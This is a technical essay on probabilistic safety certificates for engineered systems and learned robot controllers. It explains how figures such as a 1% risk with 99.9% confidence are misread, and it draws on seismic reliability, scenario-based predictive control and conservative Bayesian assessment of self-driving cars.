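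The error depends on the time $T$ and on the standard deviation $s$ of the unknown rate. When failures are rare and $sT$ is small, the first method overstates the probability of at least one failure by about $(sT)^2/2$. Consistent with this, *Seismic reliability assessment and the nonergodicity in the modelling parameter uncertainties* (Jalayer and Ebrahimian, 2020) reports that the error for an existing concrete frame was conservative, and small when $sT$ was small. The error is conservative only for the probability that any failure occurs. An owner who used the first method to budget for repeated repairs would underestimate the chance of many failures.

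Beck, Bosse and Rodrigues (2022), in *On the ergodicity assumption in Performance-Based engineering*, likewise report that earlier work found the errors negligible for small annual collapse rates. They add that the errors could matter for lifetime probabilities and for milder, more frequent failures that limit a building's use. The direct remedy is to simulate every sampled building under every recorded earthquake, which takes 4,000 simulations for 100 buildings and 40 recordings. Beck and colleagues avoid the error with less computation by using two lognormal factors, one for effects that change with each earthquake and one for properties that stay fixed, and averaging over the fixed properties last.

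The same mistake can arise when engineers measure variation across places and treat it as variation over time. *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis without the Ergodic Assumption* treats the effects of the local ground and the path from the fault as repeatable but unknown. Precariously balanced rocks near the San Andreas fault provide some evidence for this. Strong shaking would topple such a rock, so one that has stood through many earthquakes suggests that shaking at its site varies less from one earthquake to the next than records from many sites imply. The paper concludes that the usual practice overstates aleatory uncertainty and understates epistemic uncertainty, and that this matters most when a structure stands much longer than the interval between earthquakes.

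Failures can also depend on one another for physical reasons. An earthquake that cracks a column can make the next earthquake more dangerous. Der Kiureghian criticised the Poisson assumption in earthquake engineering in 2005, and *A generalized framework for performance-based earthquake engineering* (2026) replaces it with a Markov chain in which the building moves between states of damage, collapse and recovery. The building's unknown strength is a separate source of dependence, and it would remain even if repairs returned the building to its original condition after every earthquake.

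Structural engineers still disagree about what their failure probabilities mean. Besides frequencies and degrees of belief, *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* (Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues, 2025) describes a "nominal" probability, which is conditional on a model and the available observations. The paper also examines how closely calculated probabilities should match observed failures. A close match is unlikely when the structures share an unknown. If engineers calculate a 1% risk for each of 1,000 bridges, and all of that risk comes from doubt about one design formula, either no bridge will fail or all of them will. Neither outcome matches the ten failures that a frequency reading suggests, even if the 1% was a reasonable belief.

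### A failure rate for each system

Most machines are neither certain to work nor certain to fail. For a given $\theta$, noise such as gusts or sensor errors produces a conditional violation rate $p(\theta)$. This is the long-run share of runs in which a machine with that parameter breaks the specification. Uncertainty about $\theta$ then gives a probability distribution over these rates. If a scenario consists of one draw of $\theta$ and one draw of the noise, an ordinary scenario certificate bounds only the average,

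$$V = \mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[p(\theta)\bigr].$$

Li and colleagues give an example in which a structure fails when the load exceeds its resistance, and both vary randomly. If the means and standard deviations of the load and resistance are known, the failure probability is 0.27%. When Li and colleagues make these four numbers uncertain, each with a standard deviation of 20% of its mean, the average failure probability rises to 2.2%. The central 95% of the distribution of failure probabilities runs from about two in 100 million to 16%.

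An average limits how much of the distribution can lie at high rates. For any level $a$, the rate $p(\theta)$ is at least $a$ wherever $p(\theta) \ge a$ and at least zero elsewhere. Averaging over $\theta$ gives $V \ge a\,P\{p(\theta) \ge a\}$, so

$$P\{p(\theta) \ge a\} \le \frac{V}{a}.$$

This is Markov's inequality. With $V = 1\%$ and $a = 10\%$, a combined risk of 1% still allows a probability of up to 10% that the machine's own failure rate is 10% or more. The probability reaches this bound if, for example, one machine in ten has a failure rate of 10% and the others never fail. In the example by Li and colleagues, the bound on the probability of a rate above 16% is 13.6%, but the actual probability is 2.5%.

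Each row of the following table has a combined risk of 1%, and the systems outside the first column never fail.

| Share of systems that can fail | Failure rate of those systems | Chance of at least one failure in 100 runs | Chance that a run fails if the previous one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |

An engineer who wants to be 99.9% confident that at most 10% of systems have a failure rate above 10% can test a finished controller in two ways. The first is to run it once on each of 688 sampled systems. If every run is clean, the engineer can conclude with that confidence that $V \le 1\%$, and the bound on systems follows from Markov's inequality. The second is to sample 66 systems and run the controller 100 times on each. If more than 10% of systems were bad, meaning that their failure rate was above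 10%, the probability that all 66 were good would be below 0.096%, and the probability that a given bad one passed 100 runs would be below 0.003%. The probability that every run was clean would therefore be below 0.1%. The second plan needs 6,600 clean runs instead of 688, but only about a tenth as many systems. It is better when each system is a real machine or a day of outdoor testing, and repeating a run on the same system is easy.

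### Separate limits in predictive control

Micheli and Lygeros (2022), in *Scenario-based Stochastic MPC for systems with uncertain dynamics*, build the two layers into the design of a controller. Model predictive control plans a few steps ahead, applies the first command and then plans again. Their system is linear, with unknown dynamics and random disturbances. They require that

$$P_\theta\bigl\{\,p(\theta) \le \varepsilon_1\bigr\} \ge 1 - \varepsilon_2 ,$$

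where $p(\theta)$ is the probability that a disturbance makes the plan break its constraints. The engineer thus sets one limit for the violation rate and another for the probability that the rate is too high.

Keeping the combined risk below $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$ is enough, by Markov's inequality. Micheli and Lygeros therefore draw dynamics and disturbances together and use the standard condition for convex scenario programs with $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$ in place of $\varepsilon$. In their example, $\varepsilon_1$ is 10% and $\varepsilon_2$ is 30%, so the combined limit is 3%. With 26 decision variables and $\beta = 10^{-5}$, this takes 1,776 scenarios. A controller that treats the dynamics as known needs 523 for the 10% limit alone. The same scenarios also support any other pair of limits whose product is 3%, such as a rate of 30% with probability 10%.

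The simulated plant had two state variables, both of which had to stay above a minimum for five steps. Micheli and Lygeros used the bootstrap to represent uncertainty about the dynamics, drawing new data sets with replacement from 50 measurements and fitting a model to each. They repeated the whole experiment with 400 sets of measurements and tested each plan on 1,000 trajectories of the true system. Plans based only on the best-fitting model exceeded the 10% limit for about 12% of the data sets. More scenarios would not have fixed this, because they would all have used the same wrong model. Plans based on sampled dynamics had lower violation probabilities.

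This is good evidence against ignoring model uncertainty, but it does not directly test the 30% limit. The 12% is a share of data sets from one fixed plant, whereas $\varepsilon_2$ limits a share of bootstrap models. $\varepsilon_2$ would apply to the plant only if $\theta^*$ behaved like another bootstrap draw, which the theorem does not establish.

The example also makes the model more uncertain than it needs to be. It fits the model to only 50 measurements, but the method uses 1,776 recorded trajectories of five steps each, or 8,880 transitions, to reconstruct the disturbances. Fitting the model to these recordings as well would remove most of the uncertainty about the dynamics.

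### Sampled environments that are themselves uncertain

The two earlier studies of drones in changing weather, by Badings and colleagues and by Rickard and colleagues, assumed that the engineer knows every transition probability in each sampled environment. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, drop this assumption. On each sampled day, the engineer sees only how the drone moves. The engineer's knowledge is therefore limited both by the finite sample of days and by the finite number of flights on each day.

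They draw 600 environments for the drone, train a policy on 300 and check it on the other 300. In each environment used for checking, they count how often each action leads from one state to another. From these counts they compute an interval for every transition probability, and with 99.99% confidence all the intervals for that environment contain the true values. The policy's success probability under the worst values in those intervals is a lower bound on its true success probability in that environment. They use the smallest of the 300 bounds as the performance guarantee.

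A scenario theorem limits the share of new environments in which the policy does worse, but the ordinary version needs the policy's exact performance in each sampled environment. If each of 300 environments has a lower bound that is valid with probability 0.9999, the chance that every bound is valid is $0.9999^{300}$, or about 97%, which is too low for an overall confidence of 99%. Schnitzer and colleagues allow a few of the bounds to be wrong and count those environments as possible violations, which raises the risk bound slightly but restores the 99% confidence.

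With up to a million flights in each environment, the drone's guaranteed success probability was 71.0%, and the bound on the share of environments where it would do worse was 2.7%. If the 300 environments had been known exactly, the usual formula for a fixed policy would have given a bound of 1.5%, so not knowing them exactly added about 1.2 percentage points. The policy fell below the guarantee in 0.3% of 1,000 new environments. Engineers can raise the guarantee by discarding the worst environments, but discarding ten increased the bound to 7.5% and the observed share to 5.7%.

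An operator can use both numbers. On at least 97.3% of days, the drone reaches its target in at least 71% of flights. Together, these give a success rate of at least 69% for a random flight on a random day, but the combined figure doesn't distinguish bad luck on an ordinary day from a bad day. The remaining 2.7% is still a frequency among environments, so it suits the drone, which flies on many days, better than the reactor built to order.

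Some later work has returned to a single layer. The Bayesian certificate that Lefringhausen and colleagues published in November 2026 bounds only the average probability over parameters and noise. By Markov's inequality, the 5% limit for their tomato farm allows a belief of up to 10% that the crop actually being grown has at least a 50% chance of falling short. This may matter to a grower who plans to replan the same crop several times.

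### Misreading the nested result

*On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016) objects to keeping the two layers apart with nested Monte Carlo simulation, in which an outer loop draws the epistemic quantities and an inner loop repeatedly draws the aleatory ones. According to the paper, labelling and separating the uncertainties this way can lead people to misinterpret the results, especially the upper and lower bounds on the estimated probabilities.

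If we have a 1% belief that the machine that either always works or always fails is bad, its failure rate is 0% with probability 99% and 100% with probability 1%. The central 95% interval for the rate runs from 0% to 0%. A reader could easily take this for proof of safety, although the average failure rate is still 1%.

The interval also depends on which inputs the analyst treats as aleatory and which as epistemic. If friction causes 1% of the drives in a large fleet to fail, treating friction as aleatory gives a failure rate of 1% with no interval, while treating it as epistemic gives a rate of either 0 or 100%. The first answer looks more precise but is no more certain.

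Even specialists can describe such intervals misleadingly. Li and colleagues update their example with five pairs of measurements, which show a lower resistance and a higher load than expected. The 95% interval for the failure probability runs from practically 0% to 16% before the update and from 0.4% to 24% after it. The interval becomes wider in percentage points, and its upper end rises by half. Li and colleagues write that it has narrowed, which is true of the ratio of its upper end to its lower end, which falls from about seven million to 63.

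These examples give a good reason not to report an interval alone, but only a weak reason to merge the two layers of probability. If the expected loss from a single run is proportional to the chance of failure, the operator needs only the combined probability. That probability is not enough for choosing spare parts, adding a second pump or planning a hundred runs. Hickey and Langley (2022), in *Alternative metrics for design decisions*, cite the philosopher Rudolf Carnap to support keeping frequencies and subjective probabilities separate. Li and colleagues recommend reporting the full distribution of the failure probability, because its average mixes the two kinds of probability.

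An engineer can also present the distribution by showing how it affects decisions. Suppose an operator is considering 20 trial runs before putting a machine into service. If every machine has a failure rate of 1%, 20 runs without a failure leave the risk of the next run at 1%. If one machine in ten has a failure rate of 10% and the others never fail, the same result lowers that risk to 0.13%. The trial is much more useful in the second case, but the combined risk before the trial is 1% in both, so the operator cannot tell from that figure which case applies.

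## How certificates for learned controllers are misread

Suppose a company trains a neural network to control a robot arm that lifts boxes. The network, or policy, turns camera images and joint readings into motor commands. Nobody can tell when the arm will swing too far by reading the network's millions of adjustable numbers. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes that learned policies have no guarantee of their own, because networks make approximation errors. One remedy it describes is to treat the network as a black box and judge it by complete runs, as a scenario test does.

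The arm's joint friction $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1 on some scale, but nobody has measured it. The engineers train the policy in a simulator with friction values drawn uniformly from that range. They then freeze the policy and test it on 688 new draws. Each test is one simulated 20-second lift, and the policy passes if the arm stays inside a permitted zone. All 688 lifts pass, so the engineers correctly conclude that $V \le 1\%$ with confidence 99.9%. The company installs the policy on one arm, and over the next few weeks several people restate the result in their own words.

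### From the test report to the brochure

The project manager writes that the arm has at most a 1% chance of failing. That follows only if the arm's friction $\theta^*$ is one more draw from $P$, or if $P$ represents a reasonable belief about this arm. The engineers argued for neither. They chose a wide range as a precaution, but a wider range can make $V$ smaller through probability dilution. The manager also assumes that the simulator matches the arm in everything except friction. If the trained policy has the failure band from 0.500 to 0.501, this arm fails either on every lift or on none, depending on whether $\theta^*$ is in that band.

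The safety officer prefers the larger number and mistakenly writes that the company is 99.9% confident that the arm is safe. But $1-\beta$ covers only the random sampling of scenarios, and its value depends on the chosen $\varepsilon$. The same 688 clean lifts also support $V \le 0.1\%$ with confidence of about 50%, and $V \le 2\%$ with confidence above 99.9999%. These can't all be the probability that the arm is safe. With 1,375 clean lifts instead of 688, the officer could write 99.9999% with $\varepsilon$ still at 1%. On the officer's reading, the 687 extra simulations would have made the arm a thousand times less likely to fail, which simulations can't do.

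The sales team then advertises an arm that is safe 99% of the time. But the test counted lifts, and a claim about operating time requires recording operating time. Suppose the arm makes 1,000 lifts a day of 20 seconds each, friction changes with every lift, and $V$ is 1%. About ten lifts a day would fail. If the arm leaves its zone for a tenth of a second in each of those, it is outside for one second in 20,000, or 0.005% of its operating time. If friction is fixed, either none of the day's lifts fail or all 1,000 do. The simulated lifts also ended after 20 seconds, so they contain no information about an arm whose motors have been warming up for an hour.

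### More simulation

The head of testing orders ten times as many simulated lifts. At $\beta = 0.001$, raising $N$ from 688 to 6,905 clean lifts cuts $\varepsilon$ from 1% to 0.1%, but the engineers still know only that $\theta^*$ is between 0 and 1, as they did before the first simulation. No number of simulated lifts can narrow that range, because every simulated friction value comes from a distribution that the engineers chose. A single reading from a gauge with an error of standard deviation 0.05 would narrow it to a 95% interval about 0.2 wide.

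The engineers do learn more about the policy from the extra 6,217 lifts. If one of those lifts had failed at a friction of 0.8, they could measure the arm's friction to find out whether the failure matters for this arm.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measured how much simulation can add to tests on a real arm. They took a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate, gave it other objects and scored its attempts between 0 and 1. For 60 objects they ran both real and simulated trials. They then estimated the average real score by correcting the simulator's bias:

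$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j}_{\text{many simulated scores}} + \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - s_i)}_{\text{real minus simulated, on the pairs}} .$$

The real trials alone gave a 90% confidence interval 0.187 wide. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed it to 0.16. Further simulation soon stops helping, because the second term still depends on 60 real objects. With another policy, Badithela and colleagues ran up to 50,000 simulated trials, but their best methods had stopped improving by about 5,000. On one set of tasks, the real and simulated scores were uncorrelated, and simulation gave no benefit. Where the correlation was at least moderate, simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by 20–25%.

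Simulators can still be very good at comparing policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a learned simulator whose predicted success rates for six robot policies had a correlation of 0.983 with the real rates. This is strong evidence for using it to rank policies. But the comparison used 90 sessions per policy, and a policy that fails once in a thousand sessions would complete 90 without a failure about 91% of the time. A high correlation between average success rates is therefore little evidence about the rare failures that a safety certificate is meant to address.

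### What training adds

A conventional controller can also have a narrow failure band, but training a policy over $P$ can leave one because training usually maximises an average score over $P$, so a region with little probability under $P$ has little influence on the result. About ten of every 10,000 training runs fall in a band 0.001 wide.

Suppose a successful fast lift scores 1 and a failed lift scores 0. A fast policy works everywhere except in the band, so its average score is 0.999. A more careful policy works everywhere but is slightly slower and scores 0.998. Training that maximizes the average score will choose the fast policy, which always fails on an arm with $\theta^* = 0.5005$. If the engineers change the score for a failure to −10, the fast policy's average drops to 0.989 and training will choose the careful one. Whether training removes the band of failures therefore depends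 on the penalty, and for any fixed penalty, a narrow enough band will remain. Training and certification both use $P$, so a region that was too rare to affect the training is also likely to be missing from the test.

When a policy is trained and tested in the same simulator, the simulator's errors affect both stages. Badithela and colleagues note that current robot policies can be sensitive to mismatches in lighting, texture, friction and contact physics. If a policy has learned a grip that works only because simulated rubber is too sticky, the grip will also work in every test in that simulator.

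Some methods try to cover every state or parameter value. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* describes one approach that checks a learned safety condition at many points and limits its slope, and another that computes a region guaranteed to contain every path the system can take. The second is difficult because it has to pass a whole set of states through the network. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) offers scenario sampling as an alternative for systems with many dimensions. It trains a network whose values are meant to prove that the system will probably reach its target safely, and it guarantees that the proof's conditions fail only on a very small set of states. The paper states that the safety probability follows if the conditions also hold on that small set, and that sampling leaves a small chance of violation.

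### Four recent certificates

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, certify policies trained by trial and error. They sample runs of a policy and fit two barrier certificates, one stricter than the other. States that only the looser certificate accepts are "tentatively unsafe", and a second network generates such states to train the policy further. The bound on unsafe behaviour applies to new runs from the same distribution, so Prashant and Easwaran assume that the runs sampled in training are representative of those in deployment. They call this assumption trivial for their derivation, but their introduction lists differences between training and deployment among the obstacles to safety. The warehouse arm's friction is unmeasured, so the training runs may not be representative of its runs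 in deployment.

A controller designed on a simple model may fail in a more detailed one. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) began with an earlier controller for a small wheeled robot, designed on the assumption that the simulator had no randomness. In a simulator with noise, 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point ended in a collision. Their method runs the model and the noisy simulator side by side at many states, and bounds the difference between the model's prediction and the simulator's average next state. The controller then treats this difference as a disturbance to withstand. The guarantee holds in the simulator, and they assume that the simulator closely approximates reality. The 44 collisions show what can happen when a similar assumption, in that case about the simulator, is wrong.

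*Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* gets much closer to a single machine. The controller predicts the next output from recorded data and stores the error between that prediction and the running system's actual output. Its scenarios are sequences of these stored errors. To make the errors roughly independent, it keeps only one in every few. According to the paper, its theorem certifies constraint satisfaction with respect to the recorded errors, and the record becomes more representative as it grows. Suppose a disturbance occurs in one step out of 2,000 and the record holds 1,000 errors. About 61% of such records won't contain the disturbance, and the certificate then doesn't account for it. A variant that keeps updating its record performed well in simulation, but the paper notes that the theorem doesn't apply to it because the errors no longer come from a fixed distribution.

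In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025), the system is fixed and only the measurement noise is random. The method tunes a controller by trying one setting after another, and must avoid unsafe settings while it learns. To estimate how large the noise might be, it draws scenarios from a noise model and takes the largest value. It also assumes a known bound $B$ on the norm of the unknown function. In a simulation of a robot arm, the method ran for 200 rounds without trying an unsafe setting. The researchers chose a normal distribution as the noise model for that simulation and name data-driven noise models as future work.

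| Certificate | What is random | Where $P$ comes from | What follows for one deployed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prashant and Easwaran | Runs of the trained policy | The training environment | A bound on unsafe runs, if the system's runs are distributed as in training |
| Sangeerth and colleagues | Noise in a detailed simulator | The simulator's noise model | The specification holds in the simulator with the stated confidence, and on the robot if the simulator is close enough to it |
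| *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* | Prediction errors | Errors recorded on the running system | A bound on violations of the predicted output limits, if future errors resemble the recorded ones |
| Tokmak, Schön and Baumann | Measurement noise | A noise model that the engineer chooses | The settings tried on this system are safe with the stated probability, if the noise model and $B$ are right |

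Each paper states the condition listed in the last column, but it gets lost when someone later copies $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ into a slide without the assumptions.

The terms "prior" and "posterior" can also mislead. *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control* (Herceg, 2026) certifies controllers for a known linear system under random disturbances. Its prior and posterior are distributions over possible closed-loop responses, and Herceg notes that such a posterior need not be a Bayesian one. A reader who has just read about certificates based on posterior samples could easily mistake this posterior for a belief about the plant.

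### Measuring and testing the real arm

Measuring the friction makes simulation far more useful. A better gauge, with an error of standard deviation 0.005, would give a 95% interval about 0.02 wide. The engineers could then simulate lifts at 200 values inside it, 0.0001 apart, so several would fall in any failure band 0.001 wide within the interval. If all 200 lifts succeed, the policy works on this arm unless $\theta^*$ lies outside the interval, the simulator is wrong or the failure band is narrow enough to fall between the simulated values. With ten unknown parameters, measurements would at least shrink the region the engineers have to search.

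A test on the arm itself needs no friction value, because every real lift happens at $\theta^*$, under real lighting and with real rubber. If $\theta^* = 0.5005$, the first lift fails. Lifts may also vary for other reasons, such as the position of the box. If they are independent for this arm and 60 succeed in a row, the arm's failure rate is at most 4.9% with 95% confidence. After only ten, the bound is 26%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that tests of robot manipulation often stop at between 10 and 60 trials. The 4.9% bound is higher than the simulated 1%, but it applies to this arm's own failure rate, which is what the warehouse cares about.

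### Conservative Bayesian inference

Real tests are slow, so assessors would like to count other evidence too, such as design reviews or the record of similar products. A full Bayesian analysis would require a complete prior. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the assessor then takes the lowest confidence that any of them gives.

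Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars. Let $X$ be the unknown probability of a fatality per mile for one type of car. The assessor has prior confidence $c_0$ that $X$ is no higher than an engineering goal $g$, and wants to claim that $X \le p$, where $p$ is a less demanding limit. The cars then drive $n$ miles without a fatality.

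The most sceptical prior makes this clean record as unimpressive as it can. If the cars meet the goal, it supposes that they only just do, at $X = g$, which makes a clean record less likely than for better cars. If they don't, it supposes that $X$ is only just above $p$, because such cars are the bad ones most likely to produce a clean record. By Bayes' rule, the confidence in the claim is at least

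$$c = \frac{c_0(1-g)^n}{c_0(1-g)^n + (1-c_0)(1-p)^n},$$

and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln\dfrac{c\,(1-c_0)}{(1-c)\,c_0}}{\ln\dfrac{1-g}{1-p}} .$$

Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Zhao and colleagues set $p$ to that rate and $g$ to a hundredth of it. With $c_0 = 90\%$ and a target confidence of 95%, the logarithm in the numerator is 0.747 and the denominator is about $1.08 \times 10^{-8}$, so the cars need 69 million miles without a fatality. The same formula works for the warehouse arm, with lifts in place of miles. The last column below uses $p = 1\%$ and $g = 0.01\%$.

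| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Fatality-free miles for the cars | Clean real lifts for the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 76 |
| 50% | 273 million | 296 |
| 10% | 476 million | 517 |
| Classical test, no prior | 275 million | 299 |

The number of real lifts needed depends on $c_0$. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later turned out to be free of safety faults. They allow failure-free simulation to strengthen this confidence. But suppose an engineer makes the project manager's mistake of reading the scenario certificate as a 99% chance that the arm works, and enters 99% for $c_0$. This already exceeds the 95% target, so the calculation would require no real lifts, even though they are the one test that could reveal the mistake.

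The method has other limits. No amount of clean driving supports a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor stated no belief about anything better. The calculation also treats miles as independent, although *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends it to assessors who doubt this. A prior that is most cautious for one question can be too optimistic for another, so Zhao and colleagues warn against reusing it. For instance, an assessor who wants the expected number of fatalities must work out the most cautious prior for that question.

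A single failure can change the answer drastically, because under the most sceptical prior a good car would almost never cause a fatality, so one fatality is strong evidence that the car isn't good. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that the detail in the log then matters. They consider a monitor that can either brake for no reason or fail to brake when it should. Suppose the assessor's only firm belief about minimum error rates is that the combined rate of the two failures can't be below some limit. If the log records which kind of failure occurred, the worst-case confidence falls to zero after one failure and no amount of clean driving restores it, because a good monitor might almost never fail in that way. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the confidence recovers after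 a finite number of clean decisions. They call conclusions from the less detailed log dangerously optimistic, because less information has produced more confidence. With the more detailed log, confidence can recover if the assessor also states a separate minimum rate for each kind of failure.

Learned controllers raise a further problem because companies keep retraining them. Zhao and colleagues ask how much evidence a clean record provides after an update or a move to another city. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is 99% sure the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million more. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch. This is because the assessor had direct confidence in the old version's design but can judge the new one only by comparison with it.

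Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving, and leave software updates to future work. Their assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, partly because difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios (stretches of real traffic) replace only about 120 summer ones, even though both sets of evidence come from the same car on the same roads. Without an argument for doing so, simulated lifts for an arm that nobody has measured should not be given more weight than the winter scenarios.

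### A model wording

A certificate is harder to misquote if the assumptions stand in the same paragraph as the numbers. The sentence about the source of $P$ will vary. For a fleet, it should give the number of units measured and the date. For a posterior, it should name the prior and the data. For the warehouse arm, the company could write:

The test team froze version 14 of the policy and drew 688 values of joint friction independently from $P$, the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The range came from the motor maker's data sheet, and $P$ does not describe a measured fleet or a belief about any particular arm. At every value drawn, the policy completed a simulated 20-second lift inside the permitted zone. The team concludes that, in this simulator, the policy breaks its specification on at most 1% of $P$. If the true share were higher, the probability of seeing no failures in 688 draws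 would be below 0.1%. That figure accounts for chance in the draws, but not for errors in the simulator or the choice of $P$. Arm 7 has one fixed friction value, which nobody has measured, and this result gives no probability that arm 7 will fail. In a separate test, arm 7 completed 60 real lifts without a failure. For independent lifts under the same conditions, its failure rate is at most 4.9%, with 95% confidence.
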